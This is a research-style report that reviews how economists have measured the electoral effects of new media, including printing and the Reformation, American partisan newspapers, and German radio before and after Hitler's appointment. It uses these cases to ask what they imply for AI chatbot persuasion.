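# What print, radio and television show about whether democracies can withstand AI persuasion

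## How the political effect of a new medium is measured

Print, radio and television each changed how citizens learn about politics and who could reach them with an argument. Over the past two decades or so, economists and political scientists have measured some of the effects of these changes on votes, turnout and political knowledge. Conversational AI is the newest medium to raise concern about political persuasion. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini converse with users and compose each reply for the individual. Experiments have shown that conversations with a chatbot arguing for a candidate or policy can change some people's opinions, but nobody has yet been able to observe what years of such conversations do to a democracy. The older media have a long record, and the question is how much of it applies to chatbots.

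In this report, a media shock is a sudden change in which medium people can receive, or in its content, that reaches some places or people before others. Damage is a lasting loss in participation, knowledge, fair competition for office or the survival of democratic government. Adaptation is a change in law, professional practice, market structure or audience behaviour that reduces a medium's harm to democratic politics. Resilience is a democracy's capacity to absorb a media shock, or to adapt before the harm becomes lasting. By these definitions, a vote changed by a broadcast is not in itself damage. Voters change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), the standard survey of the field, counts both informative and uninformative messages as persuasion.

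### Why users and non-users make a bad comparison

Comparing people who use a medium with people who don't is an unreliable way to measure its political effect, because people choose their media. Someone who already leans Republican is more likely to watch a conservative channel, so its viewers would vote Republican more often than other people even if the channel persuaded nobody. Survey respondents also misreport what they watch and read. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) warn in *Does the Media Matter?* that, for both reasons, the usual survey study may overstate the media's influence.

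The same error can also make a medium's effect look too small. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their colleagues followed American voters through two presidential campaigns. Few voters switched parties, and those most exposed to the campaign switched, if anything, less than the rest (DellaVigna and Gentzkow 2009, working paper). For decades researchers took this to mean that mass communication had "minimal effects". But people who follow a campaign closely have mostly made up their minds already, so the pattern could appear even if the messages worked well on everyone else.

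Gerber and his co-authors avoided this problem by using a lottery. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, they found 3,347 households in one county that said they took neither the liberal *Washington Post* nor the conservative *Washington Times*. They randomly assigned 965 households to a free ten-week subscription to the *Post*, 950 to one to the *Times*, and the other 1,432 to no subscription. About 6% of the households assigned a newspaper cancelled, and some addresses never received one, but the researchers kept every household in its assigned group. They therefore estimated an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to receive a message, including those it never reached. Dropping the households that cancelled would have reintroduced self-selection, because people who refuse a liberal newspaper probably differ in their politics from people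 who accept one.

Neither paper changed what people knew, what they thought about the news or whether they voted that year. Both papers, including the conservative one, raised support for the Democratic candidate, which suggests that slant (a consistent lean in what a news source covers and how) mattered less here than getting a newspaper at all. But the margins of error were wide. With 1,081 follow-up interviews, the experiment could not reliably detect a shift towards the Democrat of less than seven percentage points, and many elections are decided by much less than that.

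### Natural experiments

Researchers cannot randomly choose half a country to receive television, so they use natural experiments, situations in which chance, geography or timing decides who is exposed. They then compare the exposed and unexposed groups.

Researchers can measure the effect of a broadcast by comparing places that receive it with similar places that don't. Signals fade with distance and stop at hills, so a station may reach only one of two towns with similar voters. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, every major television network backed the government party except NTV, an independent station that reached only parts of the country. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya compared areas with and without NTV. Like any study of this kind, theirs depends on the claim that quirks of the transmission network, rather than local politics, largely determined where people could watch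 the station.

The other common approach is to compare places that got a new medium at different times, as American counties did with television in the 1940s and 1950s. The order in which cities got stations was not random, but each station covered a large area around its city, so Matthew Gentzkow could compare similar counties that happened to receive television early or late. With a staggered roll-out like this, researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in turnout in counties that had just got television with the change over the same years in counties still waiting for it. This cancels any fixed difference between the two sets of counties, but it assumes that their turnout would have moved in parallel without the new medium, which nobody can check directly. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*,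 list other cases with the same structure, including cable television in rural Indian villages, the spread of the Globo network across Brazil, and Sinclair's purchases of local American stations at different dates.

Cable channel numbers offer a subtler source of random variation in what people watch. Viewers who flick through the channels tend to stop early, so a channel draws a larger audience when its number is low. If cable companies assigned the numbers for reasons unrelated to local politics, the numbers work like a weak lottery that slightly raises a channel's viewing in some places. Martin and Yurukoglu used this variation to study Fox News.

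Sometimes a medium's content changes while its reach stays the same. The best-known case is German radio after January 1933, when a new government began broadcasting through existing transmitters. Researchers can subtract any lasting difference between places with good and bad reception, because it was there before the change too. The same method works for print. Several newspapers abruptly swung towards Labour before the 1997 British election, and Ladd and Lenz compared the votes of those papers' readers, before and after the swing, with the votes of similar people who did not read them.

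In most of these cases, chance determines only whether people could receive the medium, and many who could did not use it. Economists account for this with an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes some people towards a medium and has no other connection with how they vote. Jun and Lee (2018) work through an example in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. The instrument is whether the local cable system carried Fox News, the exposure is whether a person watched it, and the outcome is whether that person voted Republican. The researcher takes the difference in the Republican vote between places with and without the channel and divides it by the difference in viewing. If the channel's arrival raised viewing by ten percentage points and the Republican vote by one, the estimated effect is one extra Republican vote for every ten additional viewers.

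This division is valid only if the instrument is as good as randomly assigned, affects votes only through viewing, and discourages nobody from watching the channel. Even then, the estimate applies only to people whose viewing the instrument changed. It leaves out people who would have watched the channel anyway and people who never watch television.

### The persuasion rate

Studies of different media report effects of very different sizes, partly because they reached very different shares of the population. To put them on one scale, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already acting as it urges, whom it moves to do so. The formula is

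f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here T is the treatment group, such as the towns where a channel is available, and C is the control group, such as the towns where it is not. The letter y is the share of a group that does what the message urges, so yT − yC is the difference in behaviour. The letter e is the share of a group that received the message, so eT − eC is the difference in exposure. The term y0 is the share that would have done what the message urges without receiving it, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion. Multiplying by 100 gives a percentage. When researchers cannot observe y0, they normally use yC instead.

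In a hypothetical example, 25% of people in the treatment towns watch a channel that nobody watches in the control towns. The party it favours wins 52% of the vote in the treatment towns and 50% in the control towns. Dividing the two-point difference by 0.25 gives an eight-point rise in the party's vote share among viewers. Half the viewers would have voted for the party anyway (y0 is 0.5), so dividing the eight points by the remaining 0.5 gives a persuasion rate of 16%. This means the channel won over about one in six of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted for the party.

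Yet the result moved by only two points. The persuasion rate is high because the formula divides that small change by the share of people reached and by the share not already convinced, both of which are less than one. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a more extreme example. Suppose that letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one point, that only 10% of the intended group received them, and that 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 50%. Jun and Lee point out that a small average effect may mean that the message is weak or that few people were left to persuade, and that the remedy for a campaign depends on which is true. The two-point shift is often more relevant to the health of an election, since it decides who wins. The persuasion rate is more useful for guessing what would happen if the same message reached many more people, though this assumes that the new audience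 resembles the old one.

The same example also shows what share of the viewers who voted for the party did so because of the channel. If viewers would otherwise have split as evenly as everybody else, 58% of them voted for the party, and the channel accounts for eight of those 58 points, or about 14%. Jun and Lee call this share the backward persuasion rate, and it is the more natural measure of how far a medium was responsible for a result.

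The published figures in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey show how loosely the rate and the visible effect are connected:

| Message | Outcome without and with it | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | turnout 44.8% and 47.2% | 27.9 points | 15.6% |
| Mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | turnout 42.2% and 42.8% | 100 points (assumed) | 1.0% |
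| NTV, Russia, 1999 | vote for anti-government parties 10.7% and 17.0% | 47 points | 7.7% |
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Republican vote share 56.0% and 56.4% | 3.7 points | 11.6% |
| Free *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote share 56.0% and 67.2% | 94 points | 19.5% |

Fox News has a higher persuasion rate than NTV but a far smaller effect on the result. Ranking messages by the last column would be a mistake. Nobody knew how many people had read the mailed cards, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow assumed that everyone had, which makes 1.0% a minimum. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of whether politicians who blame their opponents attract more donations, shows how much the rate depends on the assumed audience. The same estimated effect gives a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everyone in a county and about 9.45% if it could have reached only a tenth of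 them.

The formula also varies. When the outcome is a vote share, a message can work by winning over opponents or by bringing out people who would have stayed at home. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use an adjusted formula that allows for both. The simple formula gives about 15% for the same NTV figures, almost twice the published 7.7%. Their working paper from a year earlier gave 10.2%.

A deeper difficulty is that the usual formula does not, in general, measure the persuasion rate for any actual group of people. Jun and Lee show this in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, and the published version adds that the formula "often overstates" the true rate. In the worked example, 16% is right for the viewers if they started out as evenly split as the population. If 70% of them already favoured the party, the same two-point shift means that the channel won over 27% of the other viewers. For the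 whole population, including non-viewers, the data are consistent with any rate from 4% to 100%. The rate is 4% if the channel could never have persuaded anyone who did not watch. That figure is the intention-to-treat effect of two points divided by the half of the population not already in favour. The rate is 100% if watching would have persuaded everyone in that half, which the data do not rule out. All these calculations assume that the message drives nobody to vote the other way.

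DellaVigna and Gentzkow write that the persuasion rate will depend on the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believes, and they do not expect it to stay constant even within one setting. A rate measured for a Russian television station is evidence that the station moved a certain fraction of its audience under certain conditions, so it does not predict the rate for a chatbot, and any report of it has to state those conditions.

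### Exaggerated fears, broken orders, or control

People draw at least three different conclusions from the history of new media, and the measurements bear on each differently.

One conclusion is that the fears are usually exaggerated. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology; politicians take up the alarm and pass the problem to scientists; the scientists start from nothing because no theory carries over from the last technology; and before they have an answer, the worry moves on to a newer technology. Her opening example is radio, which hardly anyone worries about now. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, and in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime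 dramas.

The favourite example for this view is Orson Welles's radio play of 30 October 1938, *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly as news bulletins. The psychologist Hadley Cantril reported in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) that at least a million listeners were frightened and that several thousand ran into the street, drove off or called the police. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow reply in Slate (2013) that almost nobody was fooled. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found 2% listening to the play. Newspapers had lost advertising to radio during the Depression, so they had a motive to show that the rival medium was irresponsible. Cantril relied on a survey compiled six weeks later, after the publicity, which gave an audience more than twice as large as any other measure. W. Joseph Campbell, in Big Think's *Halloween's Media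 Myth*, notes that Cantril's total of at least 1.2 million included listeners who were merely "disturbed" or "excited".

Cantril had a defence, since telephone ratings missed small communities and homes without a telephone. But the number of people who did anything drastic seems to have been tiny. Drawing partly on the historian A. Brad Schwartz, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* that fewer than fifty people fled outside, on a generous reading. Schwartz himself made a milder claim to Michigan Public (2015), that the hysteria existed but was smaller than people tend to think.

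The panic of 1938 was mostly a newspaper story, but a single play that failed to cause a stampede is little evidence of what a partisan broadcaster can do over months. The 1930s were also the decade of Father Coughlin, the American radio priest, and of German state radio. Orben's cycle is limited as evidence here too. She writes about children and well-being, and she complains that research comes too late to be useful. On her account, research has never resolved one of these worries, and the public moves on to the next technology without the fear having been refuted. Her later position offers little reassurance, since the University of Cambridge reports her as saying that science moves too slowly to let governments hold technology companies to account, with AI among the examples.

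Others conclude that new media have broken political orders. Walter Lippmann, writing in 1922 after the propaganda campaigns of the First World War, saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, because in a democracy they are expected to have opinions on matters they cannot experience for themselves. People who make this argument today cite the printing press and the Reformation, or Goebbels and the radio. Many of these arguments rest on what Orben calls technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main driver of social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. The strong form of this view does not explain why the same medium had different results in different countries. Britain and the United States also had radio in the 1930s, and both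 kept their elections. Radio alone therefore cannot explain why other democracies collapsed, though it may have made collapse more likely.

The remaining view is that the outcome depends on who controls the medium and under what rules. Historians of the media business hold a version of this view when they treat ownership and distribution bottlenecks as more important than any single piece of content. Cees Hamelink, whose work on technology policy Orben discusses, describes a corresponding belief among policymakers that good management can bring out a technology's constructive side. Economic theory offers some support. DellaVigna and Gentzkow argue that more information and more competition among suppliers will tend to leave audiences better off if they weigh evidence rationally, but that the welfare effects are much harder to judge if persuasion works through emotion. The Russian case also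 fits the view that control matters, since most television channels carried the government's line while NTV carried its opponents', and voters with access to NTV voted differently.

The weakness of this view is that it can explain any outcome afterwards, by crediting good outcomes to sound rules and blaming bad ones on poor rules. It makes a testable prediction only where control of a medium changes and the medium itself does not, which is why natural experiments with unchanged transmitters are so valuable. Orben, following David Collingridge, also points to a problem of timing. By the time a technology's unwanted effects are visible, society has arranged itself around the technology and control has become slow and expensive, so rules that would have worked earlier may come too late.

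### What local comparisons miss

Natural experiments compare places, so they miss any effect that is the same in all of them. If television changed the kind of candidate that parties chose, or the way that every newspaper in the country covered politics, the change also reached counties without a signal, and a study of signal strength would not detect it. The estimate also comes out too low when viewers repeat what they have heard to neighbours who cannot receive the channel, because this shrinks the gap between the two groups. The national effect could therefore be large even if the local estimate is small. It may also be smaller than the local effect, for instance if rival parties respond to a hostile channel by advertising everywhere.

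The evidence is also narrow. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's table contains ten studies of persuading voters, nine on the United States and one on Russia. Most follow people for between a few days and four years, and only Gentzkow's study of television spans a decade. Later work has added Britain, Brazil and India, but researchers need places with good electoral records where media coverage happened to vary, and such places are not a representative sample of democracies. The worst form of damage, the end of democratic government, happens to a whole country at once. Researchers can compare districts to estimate how many votes radio moved, but they cannot observe the same country without radio to see whether its democracy would have survived.

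## Print: competing publishers, religious revolt and the party newspaper

The printing press is the oldest case that economists have measured. It spread across Europe in the decades before the Protestant Reformation broke the Catholic Church's monopoly on religion. Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, sixty of the hundred largest cities in western and central Europe had one. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold calculate, in a research summary for LSE Business Review, that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century, which compounds to a fall of about 90%.

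Nothing about printing itself favoured dissent, and the Church was one of the printers' best early customers. It ordered indulgences (certificates that reduced the punishment for sins), papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

### Why no ruler could stop the pamphlets

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated ninety-five theses against abuses in the Church. Books were heavy and costly to transport, and no copyright protected them, so texts usually spread when a copy reached a town and a local printer reprinted it. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap, easy to hide and quick to read aloud to people who could not read.

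Reprinting made the pamphlets hard to suppress. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) examines a sample of about 5,000 pamphlet editions from the period, 904 of them by Luther. Printers in 31 cities produced his editions, and almost half came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg. A ruler who shut one workshop left the others running, and no central government could shut them all, because the Holy Roman Empire was divided into principalities and self-governing cities.

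### Cities with a press and cities without one

It is harder to tell whether printing caused the Reformation to succeed, because cities with presses might have turned Protestant anyway. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) estimates that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

An earlier version of the paper, Rubin (2012), adjusts for city size, universities, bishops and other differences between cities. It finds that cities with a press were 9.4 points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600, with no clear difference in 1530. Without these adjustments, cities with a press were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant, because printers had settled in big cities and in places with universities and bishops, where the Church was strong. Rubin could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such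 as how many people in each city could read before printing arrived.

Rubin therefore uses distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable for having a press. Gutenberg and his assistants kept the alloy for their metal type secret, so printing spread outwards with the people they had trained. With this instrument, the estimated effect of a press is 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. Rubin thinks that presses mattered most when Protestant ideas were new, and that politics and the spread of printing to other cities mattered more later.

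The instrument is valid only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone. Rubin shows that this distance does not predict which cities governed themselves, had a bishop or grew quickly. He also adjusts for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate Protestant movement.

Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz kept cities from getting a press by 1500, since more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries had one by 1480. Zhao also argues that distance from almost any point correlates with anything that varies gradually across a map. In simulations where one location determined the outcome, distance from a different, irrelevant location still appeared statistically significant 94% of the time. Zhao then reran an earlier study that had used distance from Wittenberg to explain which German cities became Protestant, replacing Wittenberg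 with each of 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them also predicted which cities became Protestant. By this measure, being close to Rome or to Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, made a city more likely to turn Protestant.

These tests do not settle the matter for Mainz, because Zhao ran the substitutions on Wittenberg and the simulated outcomes contained no random noise, which makes false results more likely than in real data. About 70% of towns with at least 1,000 inhabitants still had no press in 1500, so being near Mainz could have helped a small town to get one. Still, the instrument raises the estimate for 1600 from 11 points to 29. Rubin argues that the Church's early business with printers had hidden much of the effect, but the instrument may also reflect other regional influences on religion. With a different statistical method, Rubin's estimate for 1600 is negative, though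 too imprecise to count as evidence against the press.

*A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) reports effects of 33 points in 1530 and 36 points in 1600. It also uses distance from Mainz, so it has the same weakness. Printing probably did help Protestantism spread, but the 29-point figure is too uncertain to treat as a minimum.

### Why rival printers mattered

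*Media, markets and institutional change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) finds that German-speaking cities with more competing printing firms when Luther's arguments appeared produced more Protestant material. Having presses was not enough to make a city Protestant, since Cologne was one of the largest printing centres in Germany and stayed Catholic.

The likely reason is commercial. City councils, which at first opposed the reformers, paid printers to produce official notices. A town's only printer could lose this work by publishing Luther, and the council might bring in a competitor. Where several firms operated, usually only one had the council's business, so the others had less to lose. Competition had also pushed down prices, which gave them good reason to offer something their rivals did not. In the LSE summary, Dittmar and Seabold estimate that one additional firm lowered a city's book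 prices by 25%. Printers did not need to agree with what they sold. Johann Schott of Strasbourg published a successful book by Luther in 1520 and was publishing the Pope's condemnation of Luther a few weeks later.

Competition might have been stronger in cities that already wanted religious change. To deal with this, Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, use the deaths of printers as a natural experiment. When a master printer died, his firm often struggled and any agreement with his rivals to limit competition tended to collapse, so new firms moved in. The timing of a death had nothing to do with what the townspeople believed. They report that this evidence confirms the links from competition to what printers published, and from there to changes in city institutions. Cities with more exposure to Protestant material were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which reorganised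 worship, set up public schools and expanded welfare.

A printer's death changed who was printing as well as how many firms there were. The newcomers may have been younger and more sympathetic to Luther, so some of the effect could come from them rather than from competition. But the method does not depend on distance from Mainz, which makes it useful separate evidence that printing mattered. Dittmar and Seabold also find that competition made the most difference where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords. Competition seems to have helped dissenters get published in places where political institutions gave them little outlet.

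None of these places was a democracy. Princes and city councils decided which religion a place adopted, and most inhabitants had no say in choosing those rulers. The Reformation, which was followed by more than a century of religious wars, shows that a new medium can help remake institutions, but it provides little evidence about how voters respond to persuasion.

### Newspapers brought out voters but did not change their party

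American daily newspapers provide much better evidence about voters. In the nineteenth century most of them openly supported a party, and they opened and closed often enough for researchers to compare places before and after such a change. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) assembles records of these openings and closures from 1869 to 2004, and concentrates on the years up to 1928, when newspapers had little competition from broadcasting.

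Newspapers are more likely to open in growing towns, where politics may be changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore rely on timing. A town's population and economy usually change gradually, while a newspaper opens on a particular date, so a jump in turnout just after the opening is probably due to the newspaper. The method also allows for trends that were already under way, but its results would still be misleading if owners tended to open newspapers just before unusually exciting elections.

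One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points in both presidential and congressional elections, or three more voters for every thousand people eligible. Most of this came from the first paper in a market, and a second or third added significantly less, so having any daily paper mattered more for turnout than having rival papers. This may not hold everywhere, since *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) finds that new papers also raised turnout in Italian municipal elections, but that the effect there was not confined to the first.

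The effect on presidential turnout shrank after radio and television arrived, while the effect on congressional turnout stayed about the same. This is probably because broadcasters covered presidential campaigns well but told people little about their local candidates for Congress.

The researchers found no evidence that partisan papers changed the parties' shares of the vote. Unlike the data from the Virginia newspaper experiment, their records are extensive enough to rule out even moderate effects.

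### Why openly partisan papers moved so few votes

Part of the answer is that readers preferred newspapers that shared their politics. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) shows this for American households in the early twentieth century. It also shows that two newspapers with the same politics competed more directly for readers than two with different politics. A new Republican newspaper would therefore have sold mainly to Republicans, many of whom already read another Republican newspaper. It could have thousands of readers, but few who were not already voting as it urged.

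Competition also limited what any one paper could do. Owners tried to suit local tastes, but they also had a reason to differ from their rivals, so a city with several papers usually had more than one political viewpoint in print. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) reports that, among the largest American cities with a daily paper in 1870, about 65% had both a Republican and a Democratic one. It probably also helped that papers declared their loyalties, since readers can discount what a paper prints when they know it belongs to the other side.

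These results apply to adding one paper to a market, often one that already had several. They do not show what would have happened if every paper in a city had taken the same side. The party press could also have done harm that these results do not capture, because a paper can keep voters from learning something important without changing how many of them support each party.

That happened in the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the early 1870s, when it emerged that congressmen had received cheap shares in a railway construction company. Many Republican papers left out the early reports, which were damaging to their party. When they did mention the story, they attacked the accusers. The *Albany Evening Journal* wrote that the story "was invented by knaves but it is retailed by fools".

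### The decline of the party press

By the 1920s such coverage was much less common. During the Teapot Dome scandal, over bribes for leases on government oil reserves, some Republican papers still suppressed stories but no longer attacked the accusers' character. Most city dwellers could also buy an independent paper that carried the news. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin found a similar change in the language of several dozen mostly small-town papers. The word "slander" appeared about one-twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, and one-thirtieth as often by the 1920s.

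Their data on the large cities show how the change progressed:

| | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailies calling themselves independent, including "independent-Republican" and "independent-Democrat" | 11% | 30% | 35% | 34% | 45% | 62% |
| Dailies calling themselves simply "independent" | 11% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Cities with three or more dailies | 31% | 47% | 65% | 63% | 61% | 55% |

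Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the rise of independent papers to larger scale and stronger competition. In their model, an owner can profit from slanting the news, for instance by taking a politician's money, but loses readers when the news proves unreliable. In a small market, the politician's money may be worth more than the lost sales. As printing becomes cheaper and the number of potential readers grows, the lost sales grow too, and the owner does better by spending money on reporting. Competition adds to the pressure because dissatisfied readers can buy another paper. As the model predicts, the independents' share of circulation rose fastest in the cities whose populations grew most.

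The explanation fits some decades better than others. Between 1870 and 1890, the number of dailies in the cities rose, and most of the growth in independent papers came from new ones. In the 1910s, however, only 26 new independent papers opened, while a net 62 existing papers gave up their party labels. The independents' share grew more in the 1910s than in any other decade after the 1870s, but growing competition cannot explain this because the number of competing papers was falling. Scale still could, and a paper that had outlasted its rivals also had a reason to avoid offending half its potential readers.

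The date of the change is also in dispute. Hirano and Snyder (2021), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, doubt that the "independent" label says much about a newspaper's content. They quote a complaint from 1928 that newspapers asked about their politics "invariably reply 'independent'". They therefore classified each newspaper by the party it had originally supported, which they identified largely from the lists of candidates printed under mastheads before elections. They then counted how often each newspaper mentioned each party's conventions, primaries and meetings. A Democratic newspaper that wrote far more about Democratic meetings than Republican ones was still behaving as a party paper, even if it called itself independent.

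Hirano and Snyder found that the partisanship of newspaper coverage declined gradually. It fell about as much between 1920 and 1980 as it had between 1880 and 1920. A single event, such as the presidential election of 1896, or a single invention, such as the Linotype typesetting machine, is therefore unlikely to explain the change unless its effects took decades to spread. The usual explanations are commercial pressure, weaker parties and rising professional standards among journalists. When Hirano and Snyder tested some of the common hypotheses, they could account for only part of the decline.

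The two studies measure different things, so both may be right. Hirano and Snyder track how papers that began with a party changed over time. They leave out papers founded as independents, which accounted for most of the growth before 1910. The news available to an ordinary city reader could therefore have become less partisan well before the old party papers did. The label "independent", however, exaggerates how much had changed by 1920. Depending on the measure, the change took between fifty years and a century, and no law required it.

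### Did governments control the newspapers?

If commercial income made newspapers independent, governments should have struggled to control them even while party papers were common. State politicians tried to control them by giving printing contracts and public jobs to friendly publishers, funding new papers and rescuing failing ones.

Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2014), in *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, tested whether this worked between 1869 and 1928. They compared the Democratic papers' share of circulation before and after control of a state passed from one party to the other. Because voters who turn towards a party may also start buying its papers, the researchers also compared states where a party had narrowly won power with states where it had narrowly lost. Neither comparison showed a gain for the party in power, and the data rule out an effect larger than about two percentage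 points. The researchers also found no consistent effect on which papers opened or closed, their prices or how often they mentioned each party's presidential candidate.

The exception was the South during and after Reconstruction, the period following the Civil War when Republicans governed the defeated states. When Democrats took over these state governments, their papers' share of daily circulation rose by about ten percentage points. Republican papers lost the government support they had received in places where much of the population was hostile to Republicans. The war had also ruined the economy, leaving few readers or advertisers to support independent papers and few competitors to expose subsidised ones. Some of the shift may also have come from Democrats suppressing Republican papers or subsidising their own.

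The exception strengthens the main result because it shows that the method can detect government influence where it was strong. It also shows that private ownership does not protect a press from that influence when it cannot earn enough from readers and advertisers to support itself. The study provides less evidence about subtler pressure, since the researchers could measure content only by counting mentions of candidates, and only for 7% of their observations. Their comparisons also depend on changes in which party holds power, so they provide little evidence about places where one party always wins.

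## Radio: the same transmitters with a new message

A newspaper that earned enough from its readers could refuse a politician's money, and a dissatisfied reader could usually buy another paper. Early radio offered less of this protection. In Germany the state postal company set up the regional broadcasters with private investors. In the United States anyone who wanted to address the nation needed time on stations other people owned. Whoever controlled the transmitters could change what millions of people heard from one week to the next.

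When the same transmitters carry a new message, researchers can subtract the lasting differences between places with good and bad reception. The evidence is stronger still when the message reverses completely. If places with good reception move away from a party while the radio opposes it, and towards the party once the radio supports it, any other cause would have to reverse its effect at the same moment to explain the pattern. This happened in Germany in the 1930s, when Hitler's government took over the stations. Something similar happened in the United States that decade, when a priest with a huge audience turned against the president he had supported.

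### German radio before and after Hitler's appointment

German broadcasting began in 1923. From 1926 a regulation forbade political content, and listeners got concerts, plays, lectures, weather reports and police appeals for witnesses. The stations carried nothing about the campaign for the 1928 election, in which the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote.

This changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government used the radio to campaign against the proposal, and from then on stations carried more and more pro-government political news and speeches. In the 1930 campaign, all the major parties got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. When Hitler ran for president against Paul von Hindenburg in spring 1932, only Hindenburg could speak on the air. The one exception to the Nazis' exclusion came before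 the election of July 1932, when the chancellor, Franz von Papen, was seeking closer ties with them. They made three radio appearances, while the government made sixteen.

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so sixteen times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in that campaign, compared with four in the previous decade, and the only other party on the air was their nationalist coalition partner. Papen's government had made it easier for the Nazis to take over radio. In the second half of 1932, it had put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour".

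### Working out who could listen

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimated the radio signal strength in each of about 950 districts at each election. They entered the location, frequency and power of every transmitter into the Irregular Terrain Model, a program that radio engineers use to predict how distance and hills weaken a signal.

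They then compared these predictions with records of radio subscriptions, which survive for 1931 to 1933. Subscriptions rose with signal strength along an S-shaped curve. Below a certain strength, reception was too poor to be worth paying for, and beyond a higher threshold, a stronger signal brought no more subscribers. They used the curve to predict the subscription rate from signal strength. The predicted rate averaged about 19% of households in 1930 and 23% in 1933.

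In simplified form, their main equation is

Nazi vote = b × slant × exposure + district effect + election effect + controls + error

Slant is 0 for the 1928 election, −1 for the elections of 1930 and 1932, and +1 for March 1933. Exposure is signal strength or the predicted subscription rate. The district effect, which economists call a locality fixed effect, is a separate constant for each district that accounts for everything about it that stayed the same, recorded or not, such as its main religion or its distance from Berlin. The election effect accounts for whatever moved the whole country at once. The coefficient b therefore measures whether a district's Nazi vote departed from its own usual level, and from the national trend, when its reception or the message changed. If b is positive, radio moved votes in the direction of its slant.

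Between 1930 and November 1932, radio's message stayed roughly the same while new and stronger transmitters carried it to more districts. The Nazis lost ground in the districts that gained reception relative to those that didn't. A rise of 8.2 percentage points in predicted radio subscriptions cut their vote share by 1.9 points.

To study the two changes of message, the researchers compared each district's Nazi vote share with its share at the previous election. In districts where predicted radio subscriptions were 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote share grew 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930, after broadcasts turned against extremists. It grew one point more between November 1932 and March 1933, after the Nazis took over.

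The radio network was growing, so Adena and colleagues repeated the calculation with reception held fixed at its level on various dates between 1928 and 1933. The effect was negative in 1930 and positive in 1933 whichever date they chose, so new transmitters cannot explain the reversal. Reception also had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio still avoided politics. In 120 tests on elections held before political broadcasting began, ten results were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about twelve.

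### How many votes was radio worth?

Multiplying these estimates by the average district's predicted subscription rate gives a rough estimate of how the elections would have gone without radio. In 1930, each additional percentage point of predicted subscriptions lowered the Nazi vote share by 0.217 points, and the average predicted rate was 18.76%. Radio therefore lowered the Nazi vote share by 4.1 points, and without it the Nazis would have won 22.3% instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, each additional point raised their share by 0.128 points, and the average predicted rate was 22.83%. Without five weeks of radio propaganda, their share would have been 2.9 points lower, at 41.0% instead of 43.9%.

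Both figures extrapolate beyond the data, because every district had some listeners. They are also small beside the rise in the Nazi vote from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, which government radio slowed but did not stop. Even so, another four points in 1930 would have left the Nazis close behind the Social Democrats, who came first with 24.5%, and could have given them more bargaining power over the choice of the next chancellor.

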